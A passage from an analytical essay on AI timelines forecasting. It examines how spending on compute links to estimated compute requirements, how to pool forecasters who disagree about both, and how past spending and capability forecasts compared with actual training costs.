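Potlogea and Ho offered several reasons why real investors spend so much less, including regulation, possible taxes on very high profits, and the cost of automating physical work. They also said the model might be wrong in ways investors can see, and that they couldn't identify the main reason. They still took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, which may be right. But forecasters can't take their spending path from a model whose first-year spending is this far from real budgets, though they can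 use it to see how the path would respond to different assumptions. GATE also leaves out competition between companies, which could raise or lower spending.

Real investors probably behave more like the ones in Davidson's model. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects that when a project costs hundreds of billions of dollars and its returns are uncertain, investors will put in some money, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to go further. Larger projects also take longer to build, so each round of evidence takes longer to arrive than the last.

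### Compute growth in the AI Futures Project's model

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI progress speeds up software research but doesn't attract more money for chips. The group sets the path of the leading company's compute in advance and assigns fixed percentages of it to training, experiments and running AI coders. The model forecasts when an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff, will arrive. It uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the AI can complete with a given reliability.

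In a given year, the company has the same amount of compute whether an Automated Coder is one order of magnitude away or five. Its compute grows more slowly in later years because the forecasters expect limits on chip production, investment and energy. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that this slowdown lengthens the late tail of the forecast. If the requirement is high, compute reaches it only in the slower years, when each extra order of magnitude takes longer than the one before. The effect on dates resembles that of a negative correlation between spending and the requirement, although spending doesn't depend on the requirement.

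The model correlates some of the inputs it samples. Simulations in which AI gets better at coding quickly also tend to have it improve quickly at "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments. Partly for this reason, simulations that reach coding milestones early tend to show rapid progress afterwards. In 17% of all simulations, successive doublings of research speed accelerate at least as sharply as in the group's previous model. That share rises to 35% among simulations that reach a similar coding milestone by 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wasn't sure this pattern was right, because if AI arrives late, far more computing power will be available and progress could then be extremely fast.

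The 2026 revisions give a small example of the problem with forecasting compute requirements and spending separately. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo reduced the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was so impressive. In the timelines model, this reduction lowers the compute requirement. The reduction and a faster trend in time horizons moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The same update mentioned that Anthropic's coding product had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Evidence like this should also raise a forecast of spending, but none of the changes listed in the update concerned compute growth.

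A few months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) confirmed that the compute series had not changed since December, and one of the forecasters had come to expect higher capital spending than the series implied. The omission probably matters little for a median two years away, but more for the later dates in the same forecast.

That update also added a formula for revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks. The forecasters use revenue as another way to estimate what an Automated Coder requires, and no money flows back into the compute series. A modeller could close that loop with one more assumption. Suppose spending rises by k orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude of effective compute. If hardware and algorithms grow at rates h and a, the total growth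 rate G has to satisfy G = h + a + kG, so

G = (h + a) ÷ (1 − k)

With Cotra's rates, h + a is 0.24. Setting k to one third gives her total growth rate of 0.36, and setting it to one half gives 0.48. As k approaches 1, the growth rate rises without limit, so the model needs a ceiling on spending.

### Spending that also buys better algorithms

Spending affects algorithmic progress as well as the size of training runs, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. A model that samples spending and algorithmic progress independently leaves out this effect.

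Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a standard economic model of research in which experiments are the only input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the algorithmic gain and E is the computation that researchers use for experiments. The larger β is, the more quickly further improvements become harder to find. If E grows steadily, A's growth rate soon settles at λ/β times E's. An estimate for OpenAI puts that ratio at about 0.95. Increasing spending on both training and experiments by an order of magnitude would then eventually increase effective compute by almost two, one from the larger training run and nearly one from better algorithms.

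The increase is smaller if human researchers matter too. In an extension of the model, computation accounts for about a third of the research input and staff for the rest. If staff numbers stay fixed, an extra order of magnitude of spending adds about 1.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. But a developer with more money would probably also hire more people, which would move the figure back towards two.

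In the earlier hand calculation, freezing spending at $1 billion delayed the date by 11 years, from 2047 to 2058, when algorithms kept improving at 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. Freezing spending also halves the growth of computation, from 0.24 to 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. If algorithmic progress halves with it, to 0.06, the gap of 7.9 orders of magnitude closes at only 0.18 a year and the date moves to 2069, a delay of 22 years.

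Whitfill and colleagues applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's own projection of its spending on computation. The projection follows the past trend until about 2028 and then slows, and they assumed that the growth rate for 2029–30 would continue. In this forecast, AI can complete month-long tasks half the time by 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend in computation continues. AI reaches 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than in a simple extrapolation of the trend. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth has slowed.

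Part of this theory has some experimental support. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, where developers used nearly the same algorithms with different amounts of computation, time horizons rose roughly as a power of training compute. However, the data came from only two families, and the gains tapered off slightly for the largest models. This was also not a test of whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, which is an assumption of the theory. If AI researchers could keep improving algorithms without more computation, a slowdown in spending would cause a much shorter delay.

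In his disagreement with Karnofsky, Barnett also expected a shortage of compute to slow algorithmic progress. If he is right, a timelines model that samples compute and algorithmic progress independently will forecast too narrow a range of dates.

Cotra assumes slower algorithmic progress for low anchors, which has the opposite effect and brings their dates slightly closer to those of the high anchors. Ignoring all ceilings, the dates for the lifetime and evolution anchors would be 36 years apart if both had a rate of 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. They are about 33 years apart if the lifetime anchor has her slowest rate, 0.09, and the evolution anchor her fastest, 0.15.

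### Demand that raises chip prices

The Direct Approach model has a top chip cost $5,000 however many of them developers want. In *GATE*, expanding the world's stock of computing hardware too quickly raises the price. If x is the yearly addition as a fraction of the existing stock, the cost of each unit, compared with its cost in a slow expansion, is

((1 + bx)^χ − 1) ÷ (χbx)

The parameter b sets how soon bottlenecks appear, and χ sets how steeply costs then rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2, because new chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised equipment.

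Suppose χ is 3 and bx is currently 1. Hardware then costs 2.3 times what it would in a slow expansion. If a low compute requirement leads investors to spend ten times as much, solving the equation gives a bx of about 3.1. Ten times the money buys only about three times as many new chips, and the rest goes on higher prices. In this case, a modeller who adds an order of magnitude to spending for a low requirement should add only about half an order of magnitude to the computation bought.

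One developer can avoid this limit for a while by outbidding others for existing chips. OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. According to Epoch AI, reaching 12 gigawatts would require capacity to grow 2.5 times a year. The price effect should therefore be weakest in the next few years, before a few developers own most of the chips.

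Expensive hardware may also reduce the revenue meant to fund the next training run. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the costs of computation and memory are passed on in the prices firms pay to use AI, and that new chip supply will help determine how quickly AI can compete with labour on cost. When demand from developers raises those costs, some customers will delay using AI.

### Whether feedback makes the forecast narrower

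Epoch AI warned that models like the Direct Approach, which extend past trends, could produce wider distributions than models in which spending responds to AI progress, and overstate the chance of very long timelines. Yet a negative correlation between requirements and spending widens a forecast, as the variance formula showed. Both claims can be true because they concern different reasons for spending more.

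In the two-requirement example, effective compute starts at 10^26 FLOP, transformative AI needs either 10^30 or 10^36 FLOP, and chips and algorithms contribute 0.22 orders of magnitude a year. Only the growth rate of spending differs between the rows below. The last two columns show the years until transformative AI arrives.

| Growth of spending, orders of magnitude per year | If 10^30 is needed | If 10^36 is needed |
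|---|---|---|
| 0.08 throughout | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.08, then 0.28 once effective compute passes 10^30 | 13.3 | 25.3 |
| 0.08, then 0.28 within four orders of magnitude of the requirement | 8.0 | 28.0 |
| 0.12 if the requirement is low, 0.04 if it is high | 11.8 | 38.5 |
| 0.08 for ten years, then none unless the requirement is within two orders of magnitude | 13.3 | 41.8 |

In the second row, spending on AI grows faster once AI reaches a fixed level of usefulness, regardless of how much compute transformative AI requires. The high-requirement scenario includes twelve years of this faster growth, while the low-requirement scenario reaches transformative AI before it begins. The later date therefore comes eight years earlier, which narrows the gap between the two dates from 20 years to 12. Epoch AI described this effect.

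The third row is closer to Davidson's model, where AI becomes useful at a certain distance from AGI. This kind of feedback makes the forecast earlier but doesn't narrow its range, because both futures go through the same final four orders of magnitude at the higher speed. Both dates come 5.3 years earlier and stay 20 years apart.

In the fourth row, investors form correct beliefs about the requirement before AI products reveal much about it. They spend heavily if the requirement is low and lose interest if it is high, so the dates for the two cases are almost 27 years apart. Investors in the last row start without such beliefs but give up after a decade of disappointing results. This is also feedback from AI progress, and it makes the late date later than it would be under a simple trend. Epoch AI's remark therefore holds when partial progress keeps attracting money for more computation,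 but fails when investors were spending mainly in the hope of something transformative.

Economic growth is another reason to expect fewer very long timelines. The Direct Approach model's central estimate for world growth is 1.9% a year, which raises its ceiling on spending by about 0.16 orders of magnitude over 20 years. In GATE, world output grows 12% a year once AI can perform 40% of tasks, even with the model's two corrections switched on and displaced workers unable to change jobs. At that rate, a ceiling set as a share of output rises by about one order of magnitude in 20 years. But if the compute requirement is very high, AI may not be able to perform 40% of tasks for a long time, and the faster growth would then come late too.

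The published results can't show how much forecasts change when spending responds to AI progress, because the models differ in much more than spending. The Direct Approach gives a 9% chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2100, and Davidson's simulations give an 11% chance that full automation doesn't. Davidson's model lets spending respond to AI progress, but it also has a median compute requirement of 10^36 FLOP. A fair test would run one model twice with the same compute requirements, once with its endogenous spending and once with a fixed spending path that has the same average.

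A model can include both feedback and a correlation, ρ, between the compute requirement and spending, provided they represent different things. If the model already raises spending when AI products earn money, ρ should cover only other links, such as investors being convinced by evidence of a low requirement before sales confirm it. The easiest way to measure the correlation that the feedback already produces is to run the model with ρ set to zero, record the requirement and the spending in some later year for each simulated future, and calculate the correlation between them. The sample should include futures in which transformative AI has already arrived by that year, using the spending the model would have projected for that year without its arrival. Leaving them out removes most of the low requirements and can make the correlation look weaker than it is.

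## Combining forecasters who disagree about both variables

Timelines models often use forecasts from many people. A modeller can average everyone's forecasts of compute requirements and spending and run the model once, or run it separately for each person and average the results. These methods give different answers, and the difference is largest when people disagree about both inputs, because averaging their forecasts can create a correlation between requirements and spending that none of them believes in.

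### Averaging before or after running the model

In the earlier two-requirement example, the largest run today uses 10^26 FLOP, and chips and algorithms add 0.22 orders of magnitude a year. Suppose one person expects a requirement of 10^30 FLOP and spending growth of 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, and another expects 10^36 and 0.04. Their dates are 11.8 and 38.5 years away, for an average of 25.1. Averaging the inputs first gives a requirement of 10^33, growth of 0.08 and a date 23.3 years away. If the modeller averages the FLOP instead of their logarithms, the larger estimate determines almost all of the average, so the requirement becomes 5 × 10^35 and the date moves to 32.3 years away.

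Averaging the dates gives 25 years, which neither person expects, and it can't be done if somebody thinks transformative AI may never arrive. Averaging the probabilities that it will have arrived by each year avoids both problems. In this example, the average is 50% from year 12 until year 38, and 100% after that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers to a question that handles "never" in a similar way. The institute asked for the probability that most of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year if that happens. The median expert's probability was 80%.

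Pooling merges several people's probabilities into one set, and a linear pool does this with a plain or weighted average. Suppose forecaster A gives an 80% chance of a low compute requirement and an 80% chance of high spending, while forecaster B gives each a 20% chance. Both forecasters treat the requirement and spending as independent.

| Combination | A | B | Average of A and B | Product of averaged inputs |
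|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low requirement, high spending | 64% | 4% | 34% | 25% |
| Low requirement, low spending | 16% | 16% | 16% | 25% |
| High requirement, high spending | 16% | 16% | 16% | 25% |
| High requirement, low spending | 4% | 64% | 34% | 25% |

If high spending means growth of 0.12 and low spending means growth of 0.04, pooling the outputs gives a 34% chance of transformative AI within 12 years and a 66% chance within 30 years. Pooling the inputs gives a 25% chance within 12 years and a 75% chance within 30 years. The average time to transformative AI is almost the same, at 24.2 years with pooled outputs and 23.8 years with pooled inputs.

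In the averaged joint forecast, the correlation between the requirement and spending is −0.36, although A and B both think it is zero. It comes from the fact that the person who expects a low requirement also expects high spending. If a₁ and a₂ are the two people's probabilities for a low requirement, and b₁ and b₂ are their probabilities for high spending, then the average gives the combination of the two an extra probability of

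(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂) ÷ 4

Here that is 0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 4, or 9 percentage points. Bradley, Dietrich and List derived the same condition from an example about famine in *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (2014). Two experts agree that drought and political instability are unrelated, but averaging their forecasts preserves this only if they also agree on the probability of drought or on the probability of instability.

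Mild disagreement creates very little correlation. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) gives an example in which one person assigns two unrelated events a 50% chance each, and another assigns them 80% and 60%. Averaging their joint forecasts gives a 36.5% chance that both events happen, while multiplying the average probabilities for each event (65% and 55%) gives 35.75%.

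### What the extra correlation means

Someone who averages A's and B's joint forecasts and then learns that the requirement is low should raise their probability of high spending from 50% to 68%, even though neither A nor B would change their own spending forecast. The increase comes entirely from giving A more weight. A gave the low requirement four times the probability that B did, so A's weight rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability of high spending becomes 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.

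This makes sense if a forecaster who is right about the requirement is more likely to be right about spending, perhaps because A understands the AI industry better than B. It makes much less sense if A is a neuroscientist who guessed at the spending figure. In that case, the modeller should give A's and B's spending forecasts equal weight whatever the requirement turns out to be, which leaves the chance at 50%.

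Disagreement between forecasters can also hide a link they all believe in. Forecasters C and D below both think that a low requirement makes high spending more likely.

| | Chance of a low requirement | Chance of high spending if the requirement is low | Chance of high spending if it is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 24% | 5% |
| D | 20% | 95% | 76% |
| Average of their joint forecasts | 50% | 38% | 62% |

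In the averaged forecast, higher compute requirements go with larger budgets, even though C and D each expect the opposite. This happens because C expects a low requirement and small budgets, while D expects a high requirement and large budgets, and this difference between them outweighs the link that each of them sees. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A modeller who wants to know how forecasters think the two variables are linked therefore has to look at each person's answers before pooling them.

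The extra correlation also adds to any correlation the forecasters themselves believe in. If A and B each held a correlation of −0.5, the average of their joint forecasts would have a correlation of −0.68. A modeller who then added another −0.5 by hand would count the same belief twice.

### Whether pooling should keep inputs independent

A linear pool can link two inputs that every forecaster thinks are unrelated, which seems odd. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) traces this objection to Laddaga in 1977. Lehrer and Wagner replied to Laddaga in *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue* (1983). They were among several people who proved that a linear pool can't preserve every independence that the forecasters agree on unless one forecaster has all the weight.

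The main alternative is the geometric pool. With two equally weighted people, it multiplies their probabilities for each combination, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For A and B, every combination comes to 0.16 before rescaling and 25% afterwards, so the compute requirement and spending stay independent. The geometric pool also gives a 50% chance of high spending whether A and B learn that the requirement is low before or after pooling. The linear pool gives 50% if they learn it before and 68% if they learn it after.

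But Pennock and Wellman showed that the geometric pool can link two unrelated events when a third event depends on both. Timelines models have this structure, since the arrival date depends on both the requirement and spending. The inputs do stay unrelated if everyone calculates the date in the same way. Suppose, though, that A thinks a low requirement and high spending give a 90% chance of transformative AI within 12 years, while B expects regulation to delay it and says 10%. They agree about the other three combinations of requirement and spending. Pooling their forecasts of all three variables geometrically then reduces the probability of a low requirement with high spending from 25% to 17%. It also reduces the probability of a low requirement from 50% to 44%, although neither has changed their mind about the requirement.

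Genest and Wagner (1987), in *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis*, proved that this is a general problem. As Pennock and Wellman state the theorem, it covers rules that calculate each outcome's pooled probability, apart from rescaling, only from the probabilities that people gave to that outcome. If there are at least five possible outcomes, no such rule preserves every independence that all the forecasters share, unless it copies one person. The geometric pool works for A and B because two inputs with two values each give only four outcomes, but any realistic timelines model has many more.

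The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds, because a modeller rarely needs to preserve every independence. Wagner (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, found that under looser conditions a group can preserve the independence of any fixed list of variables. The simplest way to do this in a timelines model is to pool each input separately and multiply the results, which amounts to averaging the inputs. Averaging inputs is therefore compatible with the theorem, but the theorem is about consistency, so it isn't evidence that averaging them makes forecasts more accurate.

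Genest and Wagner concluded that it isn't reasonable to require pooled forecasts to preserve independence. Bradley and colleagues disagreed for cases where everyone thinks two variables are unrelated because they agree about the causes. They proposed that a group first agree on which factors affect which, then pool its probabilities within that structure. This seems the better approach here, but it gives little support to treating compute requirements and spending as independent. A group that discussed the causes would probably conclude that a low requirement brings revenue sooner and so raises spending. If forecasters were never asked about the link, we can't assume they agree that there isn't one.

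Even if the group agrees on a structure, averaging each probability in it separately can give a result that depends on which variable is forecast first. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, with the events relabelled, one person gives a low requirement a 20% chance, and high spending a 40% chance if the requirement is low and 60% if it is high. The other person's figures are 80%, 80% and 30%. Averaging each of these figures gives a 30% chance of a low requirement with high spending. If the same two people start from spending and then forecast the requirement for each level of spending, averaging gives 33%. Averaging their joint forecasts gives 36% in either order.

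### When medians disagree

Published forecasts are usually medians, and these cause a different problem. Consider three forecasters who use the same model.

| | Requirement | Spending growth | Years until transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 10^30 | 0.04 | 15.4 |
| Forecaster 2 | 10^36 | 0.12 | 29.4 |
| Forecaster 3 | 10^30 | 0.12 | 11.8 |
| Median of each column | 10^30 | 0.12 | 15.4 |

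Running the model on the median inputs gives 11.8 years, but the median of the forecasters' own timelines is 15.4 years. Most of the forecasters expect a low compute requirement and most expect fast spending growth, yet only one expects transformative AI within 12 years.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, studied this pattern using the example of a court. Three judges have to find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two judges think the contract was valid and two think the defendant broke it, but only one thinks both. The court finds the defendant liable if it votes on each premise separately, but not if it votes directly on liability.

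List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule won't solve the problem. No rule can always produce complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgments, treats all people equally and treats all propositions alike. Their theorem applies to yes-or-no judgments, and they set aside degrees of confidence. Averaging full joint forecasts avoids the problem because the result is always consistent. But a median works much like a majority vote, since half the group lies on either side of it. The date of about 2090 that Hadshar calculated from the superforecasters' median inputs may therefore differ from the median of the dates calculated from each forecaster's own inputs.

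The contradiction disappears if forecasters who expect a lower compute requirement always expect faster spending growth too. The same forecaster then has the median forecast for both inputs and for the date, so the median inputs give the median date. A and B disagree in this way. Their disagreement creates a strong correlation between the two variables when a modeller averages their joint forecasts, but it doesn't make the medians inconsistent.

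One solution List and Pettit discuss is to give some propositions priority and derive the rest from them. In a timelines model, that means trusting the group's inputs over its dates. This makes sense if forecasters know much more about chips and budgets than about transformative AI, but less so if their dates reflect things the model leaves out, such as regulation.

### A procedure for asking several people

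A modeller who can still question the forecasters can avoid most of these problems. The procedure below needs perhaps twenty numbers from each person.

1. State the base year for the requirement, and say whether investors are supposed to know the requirement.
2. Ask for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the compute requirement.
3. Ask for the same percentiles of spending on the largest run of 2035, supposing that the requirement is 10^28, then 10^32, then 10^36 FLOP.
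4. Ask for a spending forecast without any such supposition, and for the probability of transformative AI by two or three dates.
5. Run the model separately for each person, drawing a requirement and then drawing spending from that person's forecast for a requirement of that size.
6. Average everyone's probabilities for each year.
7. Compare each person's result with their direct answer, show them both, and let them revise whatever they like.

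Asking forecasters what budget they expect at three compute requirements is better than asking at two, because three answers can show whether the relationship is curved. Someone who expects governments to pay for a moderately high requirement might give the largest budget for 10^32 FLOP, and asking only about 10^28 and 10^36 would miss this.

The spending forecast in step 4 is a check on the conditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a low requirement a 30% chance, and gives a $100 billion run by 2035 a 60% chance if the requirement is low and a 20% chance if it is high. Their overall chance for the run should be 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%, or 32%. If they said 15% in step 4, at least one of the four numbers has to change, and the forecaster is best placed to decide which.

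The comparison in step 7 works better for individuals than for groups, because a person can explain a mismatch, for example by saying they expected regulation to cause a five-year delay.

The modeller should keep the individual results as well as the average. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's forecast each made up roughly half of the total variation across their questions. If the same is true of a model's inputs, using only a typical expert's distribution discards about half the variance and makes the standard deviation about 30% too small.

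### How well people answer conditional questions

The procedure depends on people being able to say what they would expect if a given assumption were true. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews the research on this ability, and the results are mixed.

In an experiment, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler compared six ways of asking business students to judge the relationship between two variables, such as height and weight or two share prices. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often implied correlations outside the possible range. Students found these two kinds of probability the hardest to give. Asking directly for a correlation worked better, and so did a seven-point scale from a very strong negative relationship to a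 very strong positive one.

This is discouraging, but the questions in step 3 ask for an amount of money under a stated requirement, not for a conditional probability. Revie and colleagues tested a method closer to this. They asked people how their estimate of one quantity would change if another were higher, and then for percentiles of the first quantity given an exact value of the second. It was the most accurate of the methods they compared and produced no inconsistent answers. According to Werner and colleagues, other researchers also think it is easier to suppose an exact value than a value above some threshold. So "if the requirement is 10^28 FLOP" is probably a better wording than "if the requirement is below 10^30".

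People also confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. A forecaster asked how likely high spending is if the compute requirement is low may instead estimate how likely a low requirement is if spending is high. Moskowitz and Sarin found that showing people all the combinations of outcomes in a table greatly improved their conditional probability estimates.

Winkler and Clemen found that averaging people's direct estimates of a correlation became more accurate as they added people, and that averaging only the best performers reduced the error considerably further. But the best performers may be hard to identify in advance. In a study of rainfall, the experts who were best at judging single quantities were not the best at judging the relationship between quantities. A superforecaster's record on ordinary questions may therefore be a poor guide to their skill at judging how spending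 depends on the compute requirement.

Most of these tests used simple relationships with known answers, and many of the participants were students. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is closer to AI timelines. It surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Respondents gave the probability of each scenario and made economic forecasts under each one and overall. This design matches the procedure above, with AI progress in place of the compute requirement.

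The median respondent in every group expected annual US growth of 2.5% overall, and the median economist expected 3.5% under rapid AI progress. Economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but their forecasts for the rapid scenario varied much more. Karger and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, and less because they expected different rates of AI progress. Spending forecasts could well follow the same pattern. A panel might agree closely about the cost of the largest training run of 2035 but disagree enormously about what it would cost if 10^28 FLOP were enough, and only conditional questions would reveal this.

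Nobody knows yet whether these conditional forecasts are accurate. At most one of the three scenarios will happen, so the forecasts for the others will never be tested. Forecasts of compute requirements are even harder to test, because nobody can confirm the requirement until transformative AI arrives. Adding a few questions with conditions that people can check within a year or two would partly solve this. For example, forecasters could predict AI spending in 2029 if AI companies' revenue passes a stated level in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute could ask these questions of its existing panel, whose earlier predictions about company valuations and the building of very large data centres appear in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

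### Specialists who each know one input

Often nobody is comfortable forecasting both compute requirements and spending. A machine learning researcher may have a careful estimate of the compute required but no idea how much companies can borrow, while a financial analyst may be in the opposite position.

The modeller can still build a joint forecast if the analyst is willing to forecast spending conditional on each compute requirement. The analyst can say what companies would spend if the requirement were 10^28 FLOP without an opinion on how likely that is. The researcher supplies the probability of each requirement.

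But the analyst may not know how to interpret a requirement in FLOP, in which case it can help to link the requirement to spending through a variable they both understand, such as revenue. Suppose the researcher thinks AI products have a 70% chance of earning $1 trillion a year by 2032 if the requirement is low, and a 10% chance if it is high. The analyst gives fast spending growth an 80% chance if revenue reaches that level and 30% if it doesn't. The chance of fast growth is then 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30%, or 65%, with a low requirement, and 35% with a high one. This calculation leaves out other ways the requirement could affect spending, such as through investors reading the researcher's work, so it probably understates the link somewhat.

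With several specialists of each kind, the modeller can weight them differently for each input. Bradley and colleagues point out that a linear pool of joint forecasts can't do this, because each person's weight has to be the same on every question. In their famine example, an aid agency would want to listen to climatologists about rainfall and to political scientists about conflict.

If the analyst can give only a single spending forecast, the modeller should at least ask what AI progress the analyst assumed. The modeller can then either calculate the Fréchet bounds or run the model with a few plausible correlations and publish all the results. Either is more honest than treating the inputs as independent without comment, though the range may be too wide to be very useful.

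When no one forecasts both inputs, the modeller loses some information whichever method they choose. They cannot tell whether the people who expect low requirements also expect high spending. They also have no individual's direct forecast of the date to compare with the model's result. If the calculated date looks wrong, neither specialist can say which part they would change, because each forecast only one input.

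### When averaging the inputs is good enough

Averaging the inputs has several advantages. It works with published forecasts, and it lets a modeller take each input from whoever knows most about it. Readers can see which number produced the result and replace one input when new data arrive, without surveying the forecasters again. A group that has to justify its forecast may also prefer to agree on the reasons and accept the date that follows from them.

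It also avoids the chance correlations that arise in small groups. If people's opinions about the requirement are unrelated to their opinions about spending, the two will still typically show a correlation of up to about 0.5 in either direction in a group of five, compared with about 0.18 in a group of 31. Only five or six AI specialists answered each of the tournament's questions about compute inputs, so an average of their joint forecasts could easily have contained a sizeable accidental correlation.

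The difference is often small. If A and B disagreed by 60 percentage points about the requirement but only 10 about spending, averaging their joint forecasts would add 0.6 × 0.1 ÷ 4, or 1.5 percentage points, to the chance of a low requirement with high spending. Few timelines forecasts are precise enough for a difference of that size to matter.

Averaging whole distributions is much safer than averaging medians or best guesses, because it keeps the disagreement about each input. The modeller also needs to add any link between the inputs that the forecasters believe in, because multiplying the separate averages treats the inputs as independent. For example, if C and D both think a low compute requirement raises spending, the averaged inputs don't reflect that belief.

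When individual forecasts of both inputs are available, it takes almost no extra work to run the model with the average of each input and again with each forecaster's own pair. If the resulting probabilities for the next ten or twenty years differ by only a point or two, the simple average is good enough. A larger difference means that the same people hold unusual views on both inputs, and the modeller then has to decide whether to trust a forecaster more on one input if they turn out to be right about the other.

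## What spending and AI progress since 2020 show about the link

Since 2020, developers have spent far more on their largest training runs than the tournament's participants predicted, and AI has improved faster than almost anyone expected. We would expect to see both if the participants forecast low spending partly because they doubted that AI would progress. But this is only one case, and other explanations fit it nearly as well.

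### The cost of the largest runs

Companies rarely publish what a training run costs. The figures below are outside estimates, mostly by Epoch AI, of the computation in the final run alone. Any of them could be off by a factor of two.

| Model | Year of training | Estimated cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | $2 million to $5 million |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2022 | $40 million |
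| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 2024 | $400 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | $490 million |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training cost grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year, or 0.42 orders of magnitude. Cotra forecast that it would reach $1 billion in 2025, about twice the cost of Grok 4. An error of that size moves the date in the hand calculation by less than a year, so her forecast has held up well.

The tournament's spending forecasts have held up badly. The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 was $35 million. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while participants were still forecasting, but didn't announce it until the following March. GPT-4.5 later cost more than ten times the 2024 median, and more than the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2030 ($250 million) and their median for 2050 (about $300 million).

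The superforecasters did better on chip prices. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, at roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The superforecasters' forecast of 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2024 now looks closer to that figure than the 3.8 × 10^18 for 2025 in Cotra's 2022 revision. At Grok 4's price, a run of 10^28 FLOP would cost about $10 billion, compared with $2.6 billion at Cotra's revised price. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar had thought the tournament's price forecasts for 2024 and 2030 looked wrong and gave them little weight.

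### Total investment in AI

The combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft rose from less than $100 billion in 2020 to roughly $230 billion in 2024 and roughly $400 billion in 2025. Not all of this was for AI, especially in 2020, when much of it paid for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. In 2026 the industry's capital spending on AI alone is approaching $1 trillion.

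Very little of this money pays for final training runs. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024, including about $2 billion to serve customers, and the final run of GPT-4.5 accounted for about 6% of the total. The supply of chips is also far larger than any one run needs. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice the computing power it shipped the quarter before. Those chips could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 40% of their theoretical speed, more than ten times the computation used to train Grok 4.

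A forecast can therefore be accurate on one measure of spending and inaccurate on the other. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra and Davidson with more or less predicting the data centre boom. But Cotra forecast spending on the final training run, and the boom has been much larger than her ratio of project cost to final-run cost would suggest.

### Why the forecasts of progress were too slow

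Alexander drew on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, which compared the model's inputs with newer data from Epoch AI. The table shows growth per year. The forecast for physical computation follows from the other two forecasts.

| | Forecast | Measured | Shortfall, orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest run | 2.8 times | 3.6 times | 0.11 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times | 0.36 |
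| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times | 0.47 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall. The errors compound, so after five years actual effective compute would be about 230 times the forecast.

Cotra based her rate mainly on a study of the same image classification test as the tournament's question, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimise a model that nobody has trained. This was reasonable, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. The tournament's forecasts were also too low if applied to frontier AI.

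The participants also underestimated what AI would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

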